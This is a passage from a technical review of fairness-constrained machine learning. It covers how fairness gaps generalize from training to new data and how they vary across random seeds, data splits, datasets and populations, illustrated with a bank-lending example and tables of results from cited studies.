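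*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) later applied the method to demographic parity on the Adult dataset, with less favourable results. Using separate samples only slightly increased how often the constraint held, and the error rate varied more between runs. With the paper's own method, the constraint held as often as users specified, at frequencies from 60% to 95%.

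Training with a stricter limit makes a model more likely to meet the real one on new data. If training ends with a gap of exactly 0.05, sampling error alone puts the true gap above 0.05 about half the time. With 10,000 people in each group and approval rates near one half, training to a gap of 0.038 instead would raise the chance of meeting the 0.05 limit to about 95%, assuming no overfitting. With 100 people in group B and 900 in group A, the same chance would require tightening the limit by 0.087, which is more than the limit itself.

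A bank that knows each applicant's group can also enforce the limit directly on new applicants. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* keeps updating a multiplier after training and uses it to adjust the scores in each incoming batch. Individual batches may exceed the limit, but as the number of batches grows, the average batch gap ends up at or below it. The guarantee covers average scores, not the approval rates that result from applying a threshold. For equalized odds, the method would also need the true labels, which a bank does not know when it decides.

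### Many groups and a large test gap

*Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) studies pruning, which removes most of a neural network's connections so that it can run on small devices. Pruning can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others, so the method limits how far any group's drop in accuracy may exceed the overall drop. It updates the multipliers using true accuracy, trains the model using a surrogate, and reduces noise using stored results from recent batches.

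The table gives the largest excess loss in any group, in percentage points, for ordinary fine-tuning after pruning and for the constrained method:

| Dataset and groups | Connections removed | Limit | Ordinary: training | Ordinary: test | Constrained: training | Constrained: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, race | 99% | 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| UTKFace, race and gender | 90% | 3 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
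| UTKFace, race and gender | 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 image classes | 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 13.8 |

The constrained method met every limit on the training data. On test data, it narrowly missed one of the UTKFace limits and missed the CIFAR-100 limit by almost 12 points. Even where it met the limits, it was often little better than ordinary fine-tuning. In the second UTKFace experiment, it reduced the largest excess loss by 28 points in training but by only 0.3 points on test data. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested reliably prevents unequal harm on unseen data.

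Some of the CIFAR-100 result may be noise, because the test set has only 100 images per class. Suppose pruning changes whether the network is right on a fifth of the images but harms all classes equally. Each class's measured excess would then have a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the largest of 100 such errors would average about 11 points. The test therefore gives little information about how much worse the pruned network is for its worst class. It does show that a training result of 1.6 points does not guarantee that the network will meet a 2-point limit on new images.

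Storing past results helped less than one might expect from the noise argument. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the constrained method's largest excess training loss from 1.7 points to 1.6, and that of a competing method that equalizes losses from 9.8 to 5.7. Test results changed by about one point for both methods, well within the variation between runs.

### Measuring fairness overfitting

Laakom and colleagues measure fairness overfitting as the average fairness gap on a fresh sample of the same size minus the gap on the training sample. This separates overfitting from the upward bias of small samples, because for a model not fitted to the training data, the bias is equally large in both samples and cancels.

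One study trained neural networks on the COMPAS dataset with gender as the sensitive attribute, using ordinary training and three methods with a fairness penalty. All four overfitted, especially with little data. Some penalties slightly reduced the overfitting, while others increased it, in some cases to twice that of ordinary training.

Their bound on the overfitting has two main ingredients. One is how much information the trained model contains about the people in its training sample. The other is the size of the groups, through the term

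1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. One person's decision changes the approval rate much more in a small group, so a model can change the measured gap by memorizing just a few people there. For the same amount of information and 1,000 people in total, the bound is 2.7 times larger with groups of 100 and 900 than with two groups of 500. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and label.

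This led Laakom and colleagues to draw half of every training batch from each group. On COMPAS with gender, the demographic parity gaps on test data, measured in average scores, were:

| Penalty | 250 examples: ordinary | 250 examples: balanced | 2,500 examples: ordinary | 2,500 examples: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Statistical dependence (HSIC) | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
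| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing the batches reduced the gap for every method, by about tenfold in the two largest cases. Less overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. Overfitting should shrink as data grows, but with ordinary batches the HSIC gap hardly changed between 250 and 2,500 examples. The HSIC penalty may have been too weak, and balancing can strengthen this kind of penalty. For example, the covariance between score and group equals the score gap multiplied by both groups' shares, so the same gap produces a larger penalty when the groups are equal in size. The comparison lists only gaps, so it does not show whether balancing lowered accuracy.

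### Do adaptive methods fit the constraint too closely?

A multiplier reduces the training gap only until it reaches the limit, which leaves no margin for sampling error. It can also rise to correct a gap that does not exist in the population, if the training sample happens to understate group B's approval rate. A skeptic could conclude that a fixed penalty is safer because its weight does not depend on the measured gap.

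Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties need not generalize any better. The experiments support them insofar as overfitting also occurs without adaptation. Laakom and colleagues found overfitting both with penalties and in ordinary training. In the experiments by Cotter and colleagues, the unconstrained COMPAS model violated the limits by 0.4 points on training data and 4.6 on test data. There is also a theoretical reason. If a multiplier settles at 0.75 and an engineer fixes the penalty coefficient at 0.75, both runs end up minimizing the same function. On a strictly convex problem, they produce the same model, with the same gap on new people.

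A fixed penalty can still do better on new data if its coefficient happens to be large enough to leave a margin, but lowering ε is a more predictable way for a bank to get that margin. Engineers also often choose a coefficient by comparing several trained models on validation data. This sets the fairness weight using data from people who aren't in the training set, much as the two-sample method does. None of these experiments made a fair comparison, which would adjust the multiplier using the same validation data and bring both methods to the same measured gap before testing them on new people.

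## How results vary across runs, datasets and populations

Suppose the bank trains a model with a limit of 0.05 and finds a gap of 0.05 on new applicants from the same population. It may still want to know whether the method would do as well with another random seed, another sample of applicants, another type of loan, or applicants from another state. These are four kinds of stability:

| Stability across | What changes | What stays the same |
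|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Starting weights and order of the training examples | Data, split and settings |
| Splits | Who is in the training set and who is in the test set | Dataset and settings |
| Datasets | The task and the data | Method and settings |
| Populations | The people who apply | The finished model |

For datasets there are two things to check: whether the same setting leads to the same gap, and whether the methods keep their ranking.

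A method can give stable results across random seeds but not across data splits, or across splits but not across datasets. Logistic regression with a strictly convex loss has a single best model, so every seed leads to the same one if training runs long enough, but a new split changes the data and therefore the model. A penalty coefficient might give a fairness gap close to 0.05 on every split of one dataset and a much larger gap on another dataset where fairness lowers accuracy more.

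Even a model that passes the first three tests can fail in a new population. Suppose the bank approves 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners, regardless of group. If 60% of group A and 50% of group B are high earners, the bank approves 60% of A and 55% of B, a gap of 0.05. In a state where A has the same share of high earners but B has only 30%, the same model approves 45% of B, and the gap triples to 0.15.

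### Random seeds

A neural network starts from random weights and usually sees the training examples in a new random order each epoch. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023). They trained a small network to predict income from census data, always with the same data split, and measured the average difference between men and women in true and false positive rates. This gap varied little over 50 runs in which only the starting weights changed. Over 50 runs in which only the data order changed, it varied as much as over 50 in which both changed. The F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, varied much less than the gap.

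The most recent batches have the most influence on a model's fairness gap. When two runs used the same data order but different starting weights, their gaps rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with a correlation of 0.94. With the same starting weights and different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. Ganesh and colleagues also took 1,000 checkpoints from different runs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. The gaps became more similar as the shared sequence got longer.

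Fairness results vary mainly because some groups are small. Women with high incomes were the rarest combination of group and label in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once late in training was almost twice as high as in any other combination. The true positive rate for women depends only on these people, so a few changed predictions move it a lot but hardly affect overall accuracy.

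Adapting the weights during training does not remove this variation. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap still varied widely between runs with FairBatch, which adjusts each group's share of the batches during training. They also question whether continual adjustment is necessary. They gave ordinary trained networks one more epoch, whose later batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, and this made the networks about as fair as common fairness methods did. When the batches instead contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one, the gap became larger than in ordinary training. It grew even when the network was training with a fairness loss.

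A developer who tries many seeds and publishes the best result can report a small fairness gap that the method would not usually produce. The usual protection is to report many runs, but this takes a lot of computation for large networks. Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring the gap after each epoch of a single run instead. In their test, the gaps from epochs 100 to 300 of one run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps from 200 separate runs, and the difference was not statistically significant. Using a single run would take about one-fiftieth of the computation of 50 runs.

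Using variation across epochs in one run to estimate variation across runs is less reliable for a multiplier method. The networks used to test this shortcut had no fairness constraint, and their accuracy had stabilized by epoch 100. A multiplier that is still oscillating also changes the fairness gap from epoch to epoch, so one run could show more variation than the final models of many runs. Repeated runs would still be needed to check this.

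### Data splits

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, compared fairness methods on ten random splits of five datasets, training on two-thirds of each dataset and testing on the rest. The fairness measures varied by a surprising amount between splits, and no method was best overall. One dataset, on fire department promotions, has only 118 people, so each test set has about 39. If 20 of them belong to one group, changing a single decision moves that group's rate by five percentage points. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, also describe the effects of fairness methods as often unstable across splits.

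A new train-test split changes both the people the model learns from and the people it is tested on. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) repeatedly drew 1,000 people from a dataset, trained a new model each time and measured its fairness. To isolate the effect of the test sample, they also trained one model and measured its fairness on many samples of 1,000 people. The results varied widely in both experiments, so some of the differences between splits would appear even if the model never changed.

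The largest set of results comes from the *FFB* benchmark, which covers 45,079 runs on 14 datasets. Its most useful table for judging other studies shows how much the gap varies before anyone applies a fairness method. The figures below are averages and standard deviations, in percentage points, over ten runs with different splits and seeds:

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
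|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.35 ± 0.34 | 16.67 ± 0.69 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.13 ± 1.06 | 16.83 ± 3.48 |
| German, sex | 75.42 ± 2.03 | 7.36 ± 4.35 |
| Census income, sex | 82.30 ± 0.12 | 9.10 ± 0.31 |
| Census moving house, sex | 76.81 ± 0.32 | 0.18 ± 0.17 |

Adult and COMPAS have nearly the same average gap, but it varies five times as much on COMPAS. If a method lowered the COMPAS gap from 16.8 to 13.4 points on a single split, the choice of split alone could explain the drop.

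The German gap may be mostly noise. If a fifth of the 1,000 records were in the test set, it would contain about 62 women and 138 men. A model that approved 70% of each group would have no true gap, but its measured gap would average 5.6 points with a standard deviation of 4.2, close to the 7.36 ± 4.35 in the table. In the moving-house task, about 76.5% of the labels are the same, so a model with 76.8% accuracy is probably giving almost everyone the same answer, leaving no gap to reduce. The benchmark's general conclusion is that some popular fairness datasets do not show a consistent bias.

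These numbers also help readers judge small differences between methods. If two methods each had the COMPAS standard deviation of 3.48 points, and researchers ran each on ten independent splits, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so a difference of up to three points could easily be chance. With five splits, the standard error would be 2.2 points. Running both methods on the same splits reduces this error, and a method that brings the gap close to zero may also vary less. Even so, Chai and Wang's adaptive weights beat separate thresholds by only half a point in demographic parity over five COMPAS splits, which is weak evidence that they are better.

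### Which methods were steady

In *FFB*, fairness measures varied more between runs during training than accuracy measures did, on both tabular and image data. *FFB* recommends continuing to lower the learning rate and stopping only when it is very small, which gave steadier fairness gaps.

For most methods, a larger coefficient led to a smaller gap. The exception was adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict people's group from the predictions. Its results were scattered across the plots of accuracy against fairness, with no clear trade-off, and changing its coefficient had no reliable effect. An adversary does not by itself make a method unstable, however, because LAFTR, the method with the steadiest fairness during training, also uses one. LAFTR applies its adversary to an internal representation of each person and must also reconstruct the person's data from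 that representation.

All these methods use fixed coefficients, so the benchmark does not test adaptive updates directly. A multiplier could make the gap vary less between runs by correcting each run towards the same limit, or vary more because it responds to a noisy measurement and may still be changing when training stops. Finding out which happens would require testing multipliers on the same benchmark.

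### Does one coefficient work on every dataset?

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean test of how results vary across datasets. A tabular foundation model is a network trained once on many tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. The paper's model, FairTFM, was trained on 300,000 synthetic tables, each with a randomly chosen column as the sensitive attribute. An adversary tried to predict this attribute, and a fixed coefficient c set how strongly training worked against the adversary. Because the model isn't retrained for new tables, the same network and coefficient apply to every task.

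They tested it on 120 census tasks, which combine five questions, three sensitive attributes and eight states, and on 12 tasks from other datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. The gaps are for demographic parity:

| Model | Census: accuracy | Census: gap | Other: accuracy | Other: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness training | 77.0% | 0.121 | 79.3% | 0.097 |
| FairTFM, c = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 75.2% | 0.049 |
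| FairTFM, c = 10 | 71.1% | 0.063 | 73.4% | 0.021 |
| FairTFM, c = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 70.8% | 0.011 |

A larger coefficient c gave a smaller average gap in both collections, but at c = 25 the average gap on the census tasks was still more than five times that on the other tasks. Raising c from 0.7 to 25 reduced the gap by 23% on the census tasks and by 78% on the others. A bank that chose c = 25 because of the 0.011 result could be badly wrong about the gap on its own data.

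Individual tasks probably differ even more. The census gap of 0.059 is reported with a standard deviation of 0.14. The paper attributes this to variation across three random seeds, but an average over 120 tasks should not vary that much between seeds, and models with no fairness training have similar figures. The standard deviation more likely reflects the spread between tasks. If so, most tasks had gaps near zero and a few had very large ones.

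Some of the reduction may also come from less informative predictions. On the national versions of the five census tasks, always predicting the more common answer would be right 64% of the time on average, according to figures from Ding and colleagues. At c = 25, FairTFM is only about five percentage points more accurate than this baseline.

A stated limit should transfer better than a penalty coefficient, because it specifies the gap itself. Khatti and colleagues compared constraints with penalties on Adult and a dataset of law students, using a range of limits and coefficients. Tightening the limit consistently reduced their unfairness measure with little tuning, whereas the penalty coefficient did not offer the same direct control. They tested only these two datasets and one kind of surrogate.

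An experiment by Kenfack and colleagues seems to contradict it. They combined the reductions approach with boosted trees on the 12 other tasks and raised the permitted demographic parity violation from 0.01 to 0.90. The average test gap stayed between 0.062 and 0.072, and accuracy stayed near 78%. But a limit of 0.90 should have no effect on models whose average gap is 0.10, so the gap should have returned to 0.10 rather than 0.066. The setting they changed may not have been the limit that training enforced. Until someone explains this, the result is weak evidence against constraints.

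### Do methods keep their ranking?

The ranking of methods also depends on the data. In *FFB*, HSIC, a penalty on statistical dependence, gave the best trade-off overall but did relatively poorly on images. Friedler and colleagues found that even the encoding of race could matter. Combining all non-white groups into one category made one fairness method consistently more accurate with a support vector machine, but had little effect with most other classifiers.

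Comparing results across papers is even riskier. In five papers that *FFB* examined, reported accuracy differed by up to 17 percentage points on Adult and nine on German. Differences in data preparation and splitting contribute to this, so a new method can look much better than an old one simply because it was tested on differently prepared data.

Results on Adult can also mislead researchers about which group a method will help. An ordinary logistic regression predicts income correctly for 85% of people overall, but for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, because so few of them earn more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues call this unusual, since models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups. A method that gives more weight to the group with the higher error rate would favour men on Adult but might favour women on another dataset.

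### A changed population

The census data from Ding and colleagues cover the 50 states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can train a model in one place or year and test it in another. When the team tested models in a different state, accuracy and fairness could each get better or worse, with no predictable pattern. Somewhat to their surprise, fairness was steadier over time than accuracy, with or without a fairness method. The data cover no recession, so this stability may not hold after a larger economic change.

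More data did not necessarily reduce the differences between groups. If the two groups really differ in income or repayment, a larger sample measures that difference more precisely but does not remove it.

The bank also has to decide whether the limit applies nationally or within each state. Suppose state X approves 60% of A and 50% of B, while state Y approves 40% of A and 30% of B. If a quarter of A and three-quarters of B live in X, the overall approval rate is 45% for both groups, so there is no national gap even though each state has a gap of 0.10. Ding and colleagues found that training one national model gave significantly different results from training a separate model for each state, and they point out that researchers have given little guidance on how to choose.

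Most adaptive methods cannot correct for a change after training, because they stop updating the multiplier or group weight when training ends. The method in the previous section that keeps updating a multiplier on incoming batches is an exception. With the other methods, the bank has to monitor the gap and then retrain the model or change its thresholds.

Another option is to prepare for some population changes in advance. Ehyaei and colleagues calculate the largest fairness gap a model could have in any population close to the one in the data. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average change in people's features that would turn one population into the other. The model passes the audit if this worst-case gap is at most ε.

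In the simplest version, every applicant's features may change by up to a small distance δ. Suppose the bank's model approves 60% of A and 55% of B. If such changes could move 3% of A above the threshold and 4% of B below it, the worst-case approval rates would be 63% for A and 51% for B, a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.05. A model with the same gap today but fewer people near the threshold would have a smaller worst-case gap. This is a disadvantage of training methods that deliberately move applicants close to the threshold to make the trade-off easier to adjust.

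Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions and with a suitable δ, an audit of a finite sample can bound the gap in the full population with high probability. They also report that the worst-case measure gave more stable assessments than the ordinary gap. But someone still has to decide how much change is plausible. Their distance holds group membership and true labels fixed, so it covers changes in applicants' features but not a recession in which a larger share of group B defaults. A bank that expected such a change would need a separate test.

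### Evidence from public-policy projects

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested models on later data than the models had learned from. They studied four problems in which an organization could help only a limited number of people or places:

| Problem | Who or what to select | Groups |
|---|---|---|
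| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of going back to jail | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Neighbourhood income |
| School dropout in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk | Age relative to grade |
| Crowdfunding for US schools | 1,000 projects likely to go unfunded | School poverty |

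The first three problems came from work with government agencies, and the last used public data. The fairness measure was the share of people in need whom the model selected in one group, divided by the same share in another group. This is equal opportunity expressed as a ratio. Before any correction, the share was at least 50% higher in one group than in another, and the gap was far larger on some problems.

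Rodolfa and colleagues set separate thresholds for each group on one period's data, then applied them to the next period. This greatly reduced the differences between groups. Precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem, changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four projects, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In the Kansas project, the uncorrected models found a 40% to 100% larger share of the white people in need than of the Black people in need. After the correction, the two shares were close to equal. Results for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of each set of candidates, varied more over time.

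A small loss makes sense when there are only 500 places. Suppose equalizing the groups means replacing 40 people at 50% risk with 40 people at 45% risk. The programme would reach two fewer people in need on average, and precision would fall by 0.4 percentage points. The loss would be larger if the replacements had much lower risks. The study also had few time periods for some problems, so it could have missed small losses there.

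This is strong evidence that fairness need not lower accuracy much in practice, and that a correction can still work in at least one later time period. It is not evidence for adaptive training, because Rodolfa and colleagues made all the corrections after training. They also did not follow people whom the corrected models had selected in a live programme. Tests of the adaptive methods below also use only existing data, and none follows a model after an organization has started using it.

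### How researchers tested the adaptive methods

Most tests of adaptive methods cover a few datasets and say more about splits or seeds than about changed populations:

| Method | Datasets | Repeats | Main comparisons | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| νPI (Sohrabi and colleagues) | Adult | 5 seeds | No constraint, basic multiplier | Results with and without averaging |
| FairBatch (Roh and colleagues) | Synthetic, COMPAS, Adult | 10 seeds | Fixed weights, adversarial training | Cross-validation of the step size |
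| Adaptive weights (Chai and Wang) | Adult, COMPAS, German | 5 splits | Group balancing, covariance limit, thresholds | Search over α from 1 to 20 |
| AdaFair (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi) | Adult, COMPAS, bank marketing, KDD Census | 10 splits | AdaBoost, earlier fairness methods | Choice of ensemble size after training |
| Projected boosting (Asiaee and Aryan) | Adult, COMPAS, German | 10 splits | AdaBoost, fixed weights, reductions | Results at two limits |
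| Augmented Lagrangian and others (Kliachkin and colleagues) | Census income in Oklahoma | 10 runs | No constraint, fixed penalty | Tuning on validation data |
| Multiplier for speech (Pang and colleagues) | Emotional speech in three languages | 1 seed | Fixed weights | Three fixed weights |
| BADR (*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*) | 102 census datasets | 1 split each | Equal, balanced and min-max weights | Grid search for BADR's own settings |

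Five of the eight studies used the Adult or COMPAS datasets, and two used the German dataset. The two tests in which fixed penalties were varied or tuned each cover one task, one on Oklahoma incomes and the other on speech. None of the eight studies trained a model on one population and measured its fairness gap on another.

BADR, which adapts the group weights to a chosen fairness measure, had the widest test. The 102 datasets came from two census tasks, employment and commuting time, with 51 subsets of each. All the methods used logistic regression and compared men with women. The measure was one of individual fairness, not a gap in approval rates, and lower is better:

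| Group weights | Test accuracy | Test unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 |
| Equal | 76.4% | 0.343 |
| Balanced by group size | 76.3% | 0.347 |
| Min-max | 76.3% | 0.337 |
| All weight on one group | 75.9% | 0.318 |

BADR reduced unfairness by 14% compared with equal weights, with almost the same accuracy. Given the variation between datasets, this reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 102 datasets are subsets of only two surveys and so don't amount to 102 independent tests. In a separate experiment on employment covering six fairness measures, every method was less fair on test data than on training data, and BADR's fairness worsened least.

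However, nobody tuned the fixed weights. With two groups, the only number to choose is the share of the weight that goes to women. Researchers could try shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keep the one with the lowest unfairness on the training data. This search includes equal weights and both ways of putting all the weight on one group, so it could not do worse than any of these on the training data. It might also beat BADR on some datasets, because it covers the whole range. The paper's plots show that unfairness can have several local minima as the weight changes, and an adaptive search can stop at one that isn't the lowest. With 36 groups, a grid search would be impossible, and learning the weights would have a much clearer advantage.

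No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared adaptive methods with well-tuned fixed weights across many datasets. Cruz and Hardt's much larger study addressed a different question, comparing training methods against threshold adjustment. A suitable test would give both approaches the same target gap and number of training runs, tune both on validation data, and compare their accuracy and how often they met the target on test data. Trying ten coefficients for the fixed penalty on 20 datasets, with ten splits per dataset and three seeds per split, would take 6,000 runs. That is less than a seventh of the number in *FFB*, so the computation required does not prevent such a test, at least for small models.
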